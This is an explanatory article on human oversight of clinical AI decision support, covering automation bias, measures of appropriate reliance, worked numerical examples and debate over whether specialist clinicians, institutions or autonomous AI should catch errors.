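# Human oversight of clinical AI and the role of medical expertise

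## Clinical decision support and what it means to oversee it

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a diagnosis, a risk score, an alert or a proposed treatment. Hospitals have used simple forms of it for decades, such as warnings that a new prescription interacts badly with a drug the patient already takes. Much of the newer software uses artificial intelligence (AI) models that have learned from large numbers of past cases, and these models are sometimes wrong in ways that neither their makers nor their users foresaw. The usual safeguard is a clinician who checks the advice and overrules it when it is wrong. This checking is the core of human oversight, and it works only if the clinician can tell good advice from bad.

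### What the software does

ONC's *Clinical Decision Support*, a guide from the United States government's office for health information technology, describes a system that combines medical knowledge, in a form computers can use, with information about the individual patient in real time. The guide defines decision support broadly, including reminders and order sets (ready-made bundles of tests and treatments for a condition) as well as help with diagnosis.

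A CT scan of the head can show whether a patient is bleeding into the brain. An AI image reader analyses the scan, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist or emergency doctor then reads the marked scan and decides what to do. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement to illustrate its general account of oversight.

A risk alert model runs in the background of the electronic health record and estimates how likely a patient is to deteriorate or to develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). Staff get a message when the estimate passes a set threshold. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) describes one arrangement in which a clinician reviews the alert before anyone orders tests or starts treatment.

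A language-model assistant produces text. Chanda, Wies and colleagues built one for dermatology, named CORA, and describe it in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). CORA answers clinical questions by searching guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and includes citations in its answers. More ordinary assistants draft consultation notes or replies to patients' messages for a clinician to correct and sign.

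Clinical decision support systems differ widely in how much of a clinician's work they do. An add-on tool does one bounded task within a clinician's ordinary work, such as marking an image, raising an alert or checking a note. An expert-system design works through a whole case and returns a diagnosis or plan, as a specialist would. Historically, "expert system" meant a program of rules that engineers wrote by hand with the help of specialists, such as "if the patient has this finding and that one, suspect this disease." Here the term covers any system that handles the whole case, whether its makers wrote rules or trained a model. The same language model can therefore be an add-on tool when a doctor has it shorten a discharge letter and an expert-system design when the doctor gives it the full record and asks for a diagnosis.

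Each system also has an intended use, which is the stated purpose, users and patients for which its makers designed and tested it. If software has been tested only for detecting fresh bleeding on adult head scans, its accuracy for tumours or for infants is unknown, however confident its output looks.

### Who checks, and when

Human oversight in medicine is deliberate human activity to detect and correct an AI system's errors before or after they affect patients. The word "deliberate" comes from a broader definition by Gaube and colleagues, and it excludes a doctor who happens to spot an odd result. The person overseeing the system must be assigned and trained to do so, understand enough to see that something has gone wrong, and have enough control to act on it. Gaube and colleagues warn that a hospital gets only an illusion of human control when staff have the responsibility without the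 control. The European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems, but a legal duty does not by itself give them the necessary understanding or control.

The understanding needed for oversight can come from domain expertise, which is knowledge and practised skill in the clinical task itself, such as reading head scans. It can also come from familiarity with AI-specific dynamics, which are the ways AI systems fail and influence their users, such as losing accuracy without visible signs or explaining a wrong answer fluently. Clinical training does not prepare people for these dynamics, so even an excellent radiologist may know nothing about them.

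The timing of review also matters. In review before action, a clinician accepts, changes or rejects each output before anything is done with it. Poursoltan and colleagues use the common label "human-in-the-loop" for this. In review after action, or "human-on-the-loop", the software acts first, for example by starting outreach to a patient, and staff check flagged or sampled cases later. This saves labour, but staff can correct only the mistakes they find in time.

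Monitoring the system as a whole is a separate task from checking its output for a single patient. It involves comparing outputs with outcomes across many cases and looking for patterns such as drift, a change in the system's accuracy over time because patients, equipment, records or the system itself have changed. A radiologist who corrects one wrong report usually cannot tell whether it was an isolated error or the start of a decline.

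A pilot in Utah uses all of these forms of oversight. In it, the company Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that a licensed provider has already issued. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the output for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 retrospectively. The state monitors the whole system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes monthly reports from the company, which has also supplied analyses of cases where the AI and its supervising clinicians disagreed. About three months after launch, the office knew of no serious safety incident. But the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a licensed practitioner authorises every request, so its record does not yet show how safely the AI would perform without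 that review.

A reviewer's signature is weak evidence of a careful review. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that when clinicians barely edit a draft, it may be because the draft was good or because they didn't check it carefully. Disagreement between an AI and a human is also ambiguous, since either could be wrong. They cite a comparison in which AI models and human staff extracted quality measures from hospital records, and human error caused nearly half of the discrepancies.

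### Accepting too much and accepting too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, researchers first described the bias in aviation. They later found it in clinical decision support. A clinician with this bias may follow wrong advice or miss a problem because the software did not flag it.

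*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment, found that correct decision support cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, while incorrect decision support raised them by 86.6%. Participants acted on false alarms. When the software failed to raise an alert it should have, they also missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no software.

Unlike an alert, a clean result gives the clinician nothing to decide. *MDEF-AI*, a 2026 proposal for evaluating decision support, argues that clinicians treat a clean result as evidence that the patient is safe. On this account, the danger grows with the software's reputation, because clinicians who trust it more are more reassured when it flags nothing. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* gives the example of a radiologist who goes along with an AI that misses blood in the brain. The magazine calls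 this automation complacency and distinguishes it from automation bias, though "automation bias" in the wider sense covers both.

The opposite error, usually called under-reliance, is to reject good advice. Researchers often attribute it to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from a machine. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a 2025 study of Barrett's oesophagus (a change in the lining of the gullet that can precede cancer), examiners disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases.

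Clinicians can also consider an AI's advice but give it too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) calls this automation neglect. In the study, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without predictions from an AI that was more accurate than 78% of them. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, but on average their diagnoses did not improve, partly because the adjustments were too small.

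Warning clinicians about automation bias may teach them to ignore advice that would have helped them. Any fair measure of oversight therefore has to count how often they ignore good advice as well as how often they follow bad advice.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Questionnaires about trust do not capture this behaviour. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe that people can report high trust in a system simply because its answers match their own.

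Counting how often people take the advice is not enough to judge oversight either. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) had 13 ear specialists and trainees diagnose 100 images, first unaided and then, three months later, with AI predictions. Where the unaided diagnosis had differed from the AI's, the doctors' second diagnosis matched the AI's 79% of the time. The AI was right about the main diagnosis in 95% of the images, so most of those changes were improvements, but the same rate would have been alarming with a poor system.

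Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that avoids this trouble. The experimenter records a person's own answer, shows the AI's advice, and records the final answer. Two shares then describe the person's reliance:

- A is the share of cases in which a clinician who was wrong, and who received correct advice, adopts it. Schemmer and colleagues call this relative AI reliance.
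- R is the share of cases in which a clinician who was right, and who received wrong advice, resists it. Their term is relative self-reliance.

A clinician who accepts all of the AI's advice scores 100% on A and zero on R, and one who ignores it scores the reverse. A clinician who could perfectly tell good advice from bad would score 100% on both. The measures exclude cases in which the clinician's first answer matches the advice, because if the clinician then keeps that answer, nobody can tell whose judgement they relied on. If both were wrong at first and the clinician then finds the right answer, Schemmer and colleagues doubt that this counts as reliance.

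The method makes clinicians commit to a judgment before they see the AI's answer, which is also a proposed remedy for automation bias, known as cognitive forcing. Measured values of A and R therefore come from clinicians who have already formed a view. The values could be different in a clinic where the AI's marks are on the scan from the start.

A and R differ a great deal between experiments. The 46 physicians who used CORA adopted correct advice in 64.3% of the cases they had at first got wrong, and resisted wrong advice in 64.6% of the cases they had at first got right. The second figure is based on only 48 decisions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 51% to 78%. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 223 dermatologists sort images of skin lesions into benign and malignant.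 These dermatologists adopted correct advice only 10% of the time and resisted wrong advice 86% of the time. The tasks and the advice were different, so A and R are best read as describing particular people using a particular tool. Evidence on professionals is also limited, as 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or crowd workers.

### Two standards of success, and an example

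*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) proposes two possible standards for successful oversight. The study tested physicians on heart sounds with an AI that grew steadily worse. Under the first standard, the clinician and AI together must perform better than the AI alone, so that the clinician's involvement adds something. Under the second, they must perform no worse than the clinician alone, so that the AI at least does no damage. Gaube and colleagues reserve the word "synergy" for a pair that performs better than either the clinician or the AI alone.

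An example with invented figures shows how the standards can give different results. Suppose that in a yes/no task with 1,000 cases, a clinician is right in 80% of them and an AI in 90%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, that the clinician keeps their answer when the AI agrees, and that A and R are both 65%, close to the CORA results. The last two columns show results for the same clinician after the AI's accuracy has fallen to 50%.

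| First answers | Cases (AI 90% accurate) | Pair ends up right | Cases (AI 50% accurate) | Pair ends up right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 720 | 400 | 400 |
| Only the AI right | 180 | 117 | 100 | 65 |
| Only the clinician right | 80 | 52 | 400 | 260 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 889 | 1,000 | 725 |

With the good AI, the pair gets 889 cases right, well above the clinician's 800 but slightly below the AI's 900, so it meets the second standard and fails the first. With the failing AI, the pair gets 725 right. That is far more than the AI gets alone, so the pair meets the first standard, but it is 75 fewer than the clinician gets alone, so it fails the second. The AI's advice leads the clinician to change a correct answer to a wrong one in 140 cases and to correct a wrong answer in only 65.

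The general rule is short. If the clinician is right in a share *c* of cases and the AI in a share *a*, the pair is right in a share

*ca* + A(1 − *c*)*a* + R*c*(1 − *a*).

This clinician and the AI do better together than either does alone only when the AI is right in about 68% to 88% of cases. Below that range, the clinician does better without the AI. Above that range, the AI does better alone because it makes so few errors that the clinician rejects good advice more often than they catch a mistake.

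Scepticism does not solve the problem. With the reliance of Küper's dermatologists (A at 10% and R at 86%), the pair in the same example gets 807 cases right with the good AI and 754 with the bad one. The sceptics lose less with the bad AI, but they still fall short of 800, and they gain almost nothing with the good one. In the real experiment, accuracy also rose by only about one percentage point with AI support.

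In real cases, errors are rarely independent, because clinician and AI often look at the same picture. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists nevertheless treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence. If clinician and AI shared 60 errors in the first version of the example instead of 20, the pair's score would drop from 889 to 877, because no disagreement would alert anyone to the shared errors. Agreement with the AI does not always keep a clinician from error either. In the Barrett's oesophagus study, 9% of the changed decisions went from right to wrong even though the AI's indication was correct. The totals also treat every error alike, although a missed haemorrhage is worse than a false alarm.

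The clinician's own accuracy may not stay at 80%. Deskilling is the loss of a clinical skill through relying on AI to exercise it. If it lowered the clinician's accuracy to 70%, the clinician and the good AI together would get about 851 cases right.

The example also assumes that R stays at 65% as the AI gets worse. Clinicians who noticed the decline would presumably become more suspicious, and the second standard could then still be met. With the AI at 50% and A unchanged, R would have to rise to about 84% for the pair to match the clinician working alone. The clinicians would also have to work out from the cases that the AI had changed.

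## Three views of the clinician's role in checking AI

People who write about clinical AI disagree about whether a hospital should rely on its clinicians to catch an AI's mistakes. The safeguard view holds that a qualified clinician is the best safeguard a patient has. The institutional view holds that one clinician's check is mostly symbolic, and that hospitals, developers and regulators must do most of the checking. The handover view holds that once AI does a task better alone, a human reviewer makes the results worse, so clinicians should hand that task over. Several people accept parts of more than one view.

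### The qualified clinician as safeguard

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors in the United States, adopted policies in June 2026 that treat AI as an assistive tool rather than an autonomous decision-maker. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said that patients deserve decisions "guided by a physician who understands their individual needs." Supporters of this position base it on several premises, and they differ in which ones they emphasize.

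One premise is that an AI's output describes a group of similar patients, and the individual patient may differ from that group. In *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, Toma and Yusupov (2026) give the example of software that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia, flagging 95% of patients who have it and clearing 90% of those who don't. If 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, the software will flag 95 of them and 90 people without it. A doctor cannot tell from the flag alone whether a patient has the disease. Toma and Yusupov accept that such software can estimate a probability for the individual patient, but argue that it cannot give the certainty that a decision often requires, and that clinical judgement has to close the gap.

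A second premise is that the clinician has information the software lacks. *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis*, a framework for hospital doctors, mentions contextual factors that clinicians weigh unconsciously. A record may not show that a patient lives alone, or that a worrying blood result has been normal for that person for years.

Even a perfect prediction would leave a decision to make. A transplant surgeon might know the exact chance that an imperfect kidney will fail within five years, but the patient could still reasonably accept it or wait for a better one. AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) makes physicians responsible for balancing competing risks in light of each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* (2022) also points out that physicians,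 unlike machines, have a fiduciary obligation, a legal duty to put the patient's interests first.

None of this yet shows that the clinician has to be a specialist. Two professional societies supply that part. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), whose field is health information systems, argues in AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* that a human in the loop protects patients only if the right people, with expertise relevant to the decision, have power at the right points. It wants them in four "loops":

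- In the design loop, clinicians and patients help to create the tool and refine it.
- In the clinical loop, someone at the point of care receives the output and accepts, changes or overrides it.
- In the governance loop, people decide which tools to deploy, on what evidence and with what trade-offs.
- In the learning loop, people monitor performance, look for drift, manage updates and take responsibility when the model changes.

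AMIA's support for the safeguard view is more qualified than this list suggests. It values expertise but has little confidence in a lone reviewer with years of medical training but no computational training. It therefore asks for labels like those on drugs, with indications and contraindications, and says explicitly that having a clinician check the output is not enough.

The European Society for Organ Transplantation puts more weight on the individual professional. Its position paper, *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* (Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026), concerns decisions that are urgent, high-stakes and often irreversible. The society wants AI to augment expertise, not replace it. Transplant professionals need not become technical experts, but they should know what a tool is for, which patients' data went into it, and where it is strong or weak. Kourounis and colleagues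 warn that less experienced clinicians are more likely to defer to an algorithm, especially under time pressure, which implies that experience protects against this. They also want clinicians and patients involved at every stage of development. A working group of clinicians, patients, ethicists and data scientists agreed on these statements through discussion, without a formal vote. The statements are informed opinion, and the paper does not test whether the advice works.

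The argument from population statistics seems to me the weakest part of the case, and I would not rely heavily on it.

A doctor's judgement also draws on earlier patients, and if the AI lacks a fact about the current patient, someone can often supply it. The safeguard view is stronger where the relevant facts come from examining or talking to the patient, and where the choice depends on what the patient wants. Its holders must also assume, though they rarely say so, that clinicians who have this knowledge use it to tell good advice from bad.

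### Oversight as the work of institutions

An endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees what looks like a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, they must document and justify the decision and reassure the patient, and they may be liable if the AI turns out to be right. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) use this case to argue that current arrangements shift responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. They write that these arrangements rest on "a fragile assumption" that clinicians can care for patients and reliably catch a complex system's errors at the same time.

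The endocrinologist in this story has ample specialist knowledge, but using it to reject the flag is harder to defend than accepting the flag.

In *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint in *The Lancet*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue that human-in-the-loop oversight "functions more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection." They give three connected reasons. First, AI can amplify existing inequities on a scale that no single prejudiced doctor could match. Second, some harms fall on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, and oversight that assumes one neutral reviewer will miss them. Third, time pressure and other constraints keep clinicians from questioning the output properly.

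Errors that affect overlapping groups are hard for one doctor to detect, partly because each doctor sees few patients from any such group. Suppose a tool misses cancers twice as often in older women from one ethnic minority as in everyone else. A doctor who sees four such patients a year has almost no chance of noticing, however skilled or fair-minded, but someone who compares results across ten hospitals might.

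Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen turn the criticism into a list of requirements. Their comment in *npj Digital Medicine*, which Duke Health's *Comment* summarises, sets four conditions for human judgement to work as a safety mechanism. Applied to the thyroid case, they come out roughly as follows:

- Knowledge of the system. The endocrinologist needs to know, for example, how often this tool flags harmless cysts.
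- Time to assess the output. A second look at the scan has to fit into the appointment.
- Authority to challenge the recommendation. The hospital must accept a reasoned override without treating it as misconduct.
- Practical ability to intervene. If the software has already booked the biopsy, the doctor needs a way to cancel it.

*From model failure to system harm* gives a matching list in more technical terms: epistemic capacity, cognitive space, decisional authority and intervention effectiveness. A check can fail if any one of these is missing. For example, a doctor with the knowledge, the authority and a cancel button, but only twenty seconds per case, will still approve most of what appears on the screen.

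Van de Sande and colleagues don't list clinical expertise as a separate condition, presumably because they take it for granted. Clinicians can't create any of the four conditions alone. Managers set staffing levels and decide what happens to people who override the software. Developers know how it behaves and build its controls. Van de Sande and colleagues therefore want hospitals to plan for oversight from a system's purchase until its retirement, rather than rely on individual vigilance.

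*Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a scoping review, distinguishes between who carries out a task, who has the authority to decide, and who must answer for the result. The reviewers found no study that evaluated accountability or redress after an AI-related error. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that patients should be able to contest an AI-influenced decision and obtain human review, and that a right to refuse AI means little if no reasonable alternative exists.

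In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholson Price distinguishes three levels of governance. Regulators or national laboratories can check a product centrally, and a hospital can check whether it works in its own setting. The rest falls to the provider in the room, who Price thinks is poorly prepared for the burden. Price asks how policymakers should set performance standards that allow for the variability of human reviewers. Under such standards, a regulator could not treat a tool as safe merely because an ideal doctor would catch its errors, since its actual users will be imperfect and will differ from one another.

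Abulibdeh and colleagues want more radical changes. They propose that clinicians treat AI as one voice in a joint deliberation, that communities govern these systems and can suspend harmful ones, and that liability move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. *From model failure to system harm* divides responsibility more conventionally. It makes developers responsible for the data and known limitations, and hospitals responsible for local testing and monitoring. Clinicians get usable information about uncertainty, along with the time and authority to override the AI.

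There is stronger evidence that individuals fail at checking AI than that institutions succeed at it. *From model failure to system harm* acknowledges that there is little evidence that governance reduces harm to patients, and describes its own controls as safeguards that still need testing. Audits are also slow. An audit next month might show that the thyroid tool raises too many alarms, but the patient needs a decision today. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that in many poorer countries, where clinicians have very large caseloads, it is unrealistic to assume that a human will always be available to check. Institutions in those countries may also struggle to find staff for monitoring and community governance.

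### Handing tasks over to AI

Many defences of human review assume that a person and a computer together will do better than either alone. Informaticians call this the fundamental theorem of informatics. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) argues that recent results contradict it, because on complex medical reasoning tasks, AI systems alone can outperform people with access to the same systems.

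The boldest version of the handover view is an August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* by Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026). Its argument runs in steps:

1. AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five cognitive tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
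2. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly while physicians risk deskilling.
3. When AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than a human and an AI together.
4. So people who review the AI to correct its errors are "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance."

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that Emanuel and colleagues support this step with a meta-analysis of 106 experiments and with the history of chess, where by 2017 computers alone had surpassed the best human-computer teams. They explain it partly by algorithm aversion, which they say is strongest among highly trained experts.

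Emanuel made a simpler version of this argument in an interview, Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), saying that the better the AI becomes, the more likely it is that a doctor who overrules it is making a mistake. Suppose an AI is right in 99.9% of 10,000 cases and a clinician in 80%, with the reliance measures A and R both at 65% and errors independent as before. The AI gets ten cases wrong. The clinician would have got eight of those right, and rejects the AI's advice in about five. But the clinician is also wrong at first in about 2,000 cases where the AI is right, and rejects the correct advice in about 700 of them. Review therefore removes about five errors and adds about 700. Even a clinician who caught all eight mistakes would have to accept the correct advice in about 99.6% of those 2,000 cases to break even.

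These figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. No hospital can assume that its AI is right 99.9% of the time, and the calculation again treats every error as equally serious. Review can also slow treatment. In a trial that Emanuel and colleagues cite, patients with diabetes reached their best insulin dose in a median of 15 days when an AI adjusted it, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

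Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol hold a more moderate version of this view. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) presents their editorial on radiology. They object to mixing AI and human judgement. Rajpurkar says radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," but also that "neither fully integrated assistive approaches nor complete automation are optimal." They propose separating the roles, and Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor' between AI* quotes their proposal to give the AI and the radiologist "complementary yet separate responsibilities."

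Radiologists and AI can divide the work in several ways. The AI might prepare the patient's history before the radiologist interprets the image, or it might draft the report afterward. A human still reads every scan in both arrangements, but under what Rajpurkar and Topol call case allocation, the AI handles some cases entirely, for example by clearing normal screening images and passing the rest to a radiologist.

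*Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a later keynote in which Rajpurkar proposed dividing cases by the AI's confidence. The AI would read the cases it is confident about, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they were unsure. Another invented example shows the appeal. Suppose the AI is confident in 800 of 1,000 cases and right in 99% of those, but right in only 60% of the other 200. The clinician is right in 80% of each group, and A and R are both 65%.

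| Arrangement | Right in the 800 confident cases | Right in the other 200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 792 | 120 | 912 |
| Clinician reviews the AI's answer in every case | 741 | 153 | 894 |
| AI takes the confident cases, clinician alone takes the rest | 792 | 160 | 952 |

Dividing the work does better here than either automation or universal review, but the gain depends on the clinician being better than the AI at the remaining cases. Toma and Yusupov object that automating routine work leaves clinicians with only the hardest diagnoses, while their skills fade because they no longer practice on easier ones. If the clinician were right in only 60% of the remaining cases, the total would fall to 912, no better than the AI alone. The AI's confidence must also be a reliable guide to its accuracy, because if it were often confidently wrong, its worst mistakes would go unreviewed.

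Some hospital leaders would move faster to replace radiologists with AI. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* quotes Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals: "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." The columnist, who works for a company that sells AI to radiologists, disagrees, arguing that AI does not yet replicate judgement.

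Topol is not persuaded by the *JAMA* essay either. According to Southwick, he objects that the studies behind it did not take place in real-world medicine, so the claim that AI may outperform doctors "remains unproven." Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, and reply that rules on liability and payment are holding up real-world studies. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some workflows by 2030, not for all of medicine now. Two of the four have a financial stake. Neal Khosla runs the virtual-care company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. The AMA also has an interest, because it represents physicians, whose role is being debated.

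In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), Whyte responded to the essay that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. That may be true, but it does not address the argument, because Emanuel and colleagues could be right about the five tasks even if medicine consists of much more.

### Where the views agree

The three views disagree less than the slogans suggest, and none defends a reviewer who approves AI output without checking it. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* supports keeping the clinician's supervisory role, and its requirements are much the same as those of van de Sande and colleagues: clinicians should understand how the system fails, have access to the underlying clinical information, and have the time and authority to reject the output. It adds that clinicians should be able to work safely when the system is unavailable.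 Emanuel agrees, because a power cut or cyberattack would force doctors to treat patients without AI.

The AMA states in its framework that the aim "is not to preserve every task physicians perform today," and it expects physicians to help decide which work technology can safely support. Rajpurkar and Topol want independent bodies to certify AI systems for clinical use.

People with different views of the clinician's role sometimes share a concern but draw opposite conclusions from it. Kourounis and colleagues, who are transplant specialists, and Emanuel and colleagues both worry that doctors who rely on AI will lose skills. Kourounis and colleagues conclude that doctors should regularly practise with the AI switched off. Emanuel and colleagues see the loss of skills as a reason to expect human review to become less and less useful.

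### The questions that divide them

Seven questions separate the views. Evidence can go a long way towards answering the first six.

1. Does specialist knowledge catch errors? The safeguard view needs experts to resist bad advice more often than novices do. If experts also reject more good advice, as Emanuel and colleagues suggest, their expertise could raise R, lower A and leave patients no better off.
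2. Does a clear task help? A narrow, well-defined job gives the reviewer something definite to check. It may also be the kind of job that AI can soon do alone.
3. Does knowledge of AI help? Both the transplant society and van de Sande and colleagues assume that it does. But knowing in general that AI makes mistakes is different from recognising one.
4. Does design matter? Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, argue that most decision-support tools hand doctors "ready-made conclusions" that compete with their judgement, when they should support the reasoning that leads to a conclusion. If they are right, the poor results of some human-AI pairs may be the fault of the tools, and step 3 of the *JAMA* argument would hold only for present designs.
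5. Do skills last? A reviewer who could catch the AI's errors this year may not be able to after five years of relying on it. If practice without AI preserves the skill, the safeguard view survives. If it doesn't, review will get weaker just as the systems take on more.
6. Do institutions do better? The institutional view needs hospitals to find failures that individual clinicians miss, and to find them soon enough to matter. A committee that meets quarterly and approves whatever it receives would be as symbolic as a hurried signature.
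7. Who should answer for mistakes? *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis* holds the physician ultimately responsible. Abulibdeh and colleagues would shift liability to the organisations behind the tool. Where an AI handles a case alone, there may be no clinician to blame, and Southwick quotes Emanuel's admission that people are "a little more forgiving of death by human than death by machine." Accuracy figures can't settle this question, because it is partly about fairness: whether it is right to blame a doctor for missing an error that they had neither the time nor the information to find.

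## Does specialist knowledge protect against wrong AI advice?

Experts are more likely than novices to reach the right answer after an AI gives wrong advice, but they are far from immune to it. In some studies, they also reject more of the advice that would have helped them. Whether specialist knowledge makes them better overseers depends on which effect is larger and on how a study defines "expert".

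### How knowledge could expose a wrong answer

Orson Xu, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, says in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that an expert can judge an AI's explanation "against an existing body of knowledge." For someone with less experience, he says, the explanation "may become part of the evidence that convinces them." In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu also says that a clinician usually has a diagnosis in mind already and checks the AI's answer against it.

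*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes a picture of a dysplastic naevus, a mole that looks irregular but is not cancer. The AI called it melanoma, and a language model justified this by pointing out that the mole's two halves did not match. The laypeople in the experiment had just read that asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, so anyone who compared the explanation with the picture would have found support for it. A dermatologist would know that harmless irregular moles are often asymmetrical too.

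Specialists can catch wrong AI advice by checking it against what they know, but only if they know something that conflicts with it. When the AI suggests a wrong diagnosis that a competent specialist might well have made, the specialist has little reason to object. Checking can also do harm, because an expert whose first diagnosis is wrong will test good advice against a mistaken belief and may reject it.

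### What the studies show together

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest review of the evidence. It covers 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each, 34 of which examined expertise. In nine of the 34, AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts by similar amounts. Experts gained more in two, and non-experts gained more in six. The rest looked at other outcomes, such as trust, or did not compare gains in this way.

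Researchers defined "expert" differently across these studies. Some used years of experience and others used level of training, so a fully qualified hospital doctor could be the expert when compared with residents and the non-expert when compared with subspecialists. Nearly all the non-experts were qualified or trainee health professionals, because Jackson and colleagues excluded studies of people without relevant clinical knowledge.

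Even with a single definition, these counts would not say who is better at catching errors. A clinician's gain from AI depends heavily on how much room they have to improve. Subtracting the clinician's own accuracy, *c*, from the earlier formula for the pair gives the gain, where *a* is again the AI's accuracy, A the share of good advice adopted and R the share of bad advice resisted:

A(1 − *c*)*a* − (1 − R)*c*(1 − *a*).

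Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases, and that on their own a novice is right in 60% and an expert in 90%. When their own answer is wrong and the AI's is right, both switch to the AI's answer 65% of the time (A). When their own answer is right and the AI's is wrong, both keep their answer 65% of the time (R). With the AI's help, the novice's accuracy rises by about 21 percentage points and the expert's by fewer than three. A study of these two people would find a much larger benefit for the novice, even though both were equally good at telling good advice from bad.

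Few of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed directly address wrong advice. Only 13 analysed correct and incorrect advice separately, and two reported that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. Of the ten studies that recorded what clinicians did with the advice, five found that experts agreed with the AI less often and five found no clear relationship. Four of the five studies of attitudes found that experts trusted the AI less or thought it less helpful. Less agreement and less trust could reflect better judgement or just a dislike of taking advice. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinics.

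### Skin pictures and mammograms

The strongest recent evidence for the protective effect comes from a study by Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Its two main experiments had nearly 800 participants.

In one experiment, 623 laypeople judged whether each of 12 skin pictures showed a melanoma or an ordinary mole. The AI was right about ten pictures and wrong about two. Some participants saw only its prediction and stated confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar pictures, or an explanation written by a language model. With written explanations, correct advice raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 21.1. With the prediction and confidence alone, correct advice raised accuracy by 8.6 points and wrong advice lowered it by 14.6.

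In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians saw pictures of skin diseases and typed up to three possible diagnoses. AI advice raised the accuracy of their first choice by 21.5 points overall. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whichever kind of explanation they saw, a result Columbia DBMI calls "expertise as a firewall".

That description is too strong. Without AI, the physicians' first choice was right in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong advice could rarely make them less accurate. Each of the 153 physicians saw wrong advice in two or three cases. If they were right at their usual rate in those cases, wrong advice could have changed only about 44 correct answers across the whole group. Replacing their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would not have lowered their accuracy. Wrong advice could reduce the laypeople's accuracy far more, because they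 were right about 70% of the time on an easier question. Xu and colleagues say that the two experiments are not directly comparable.

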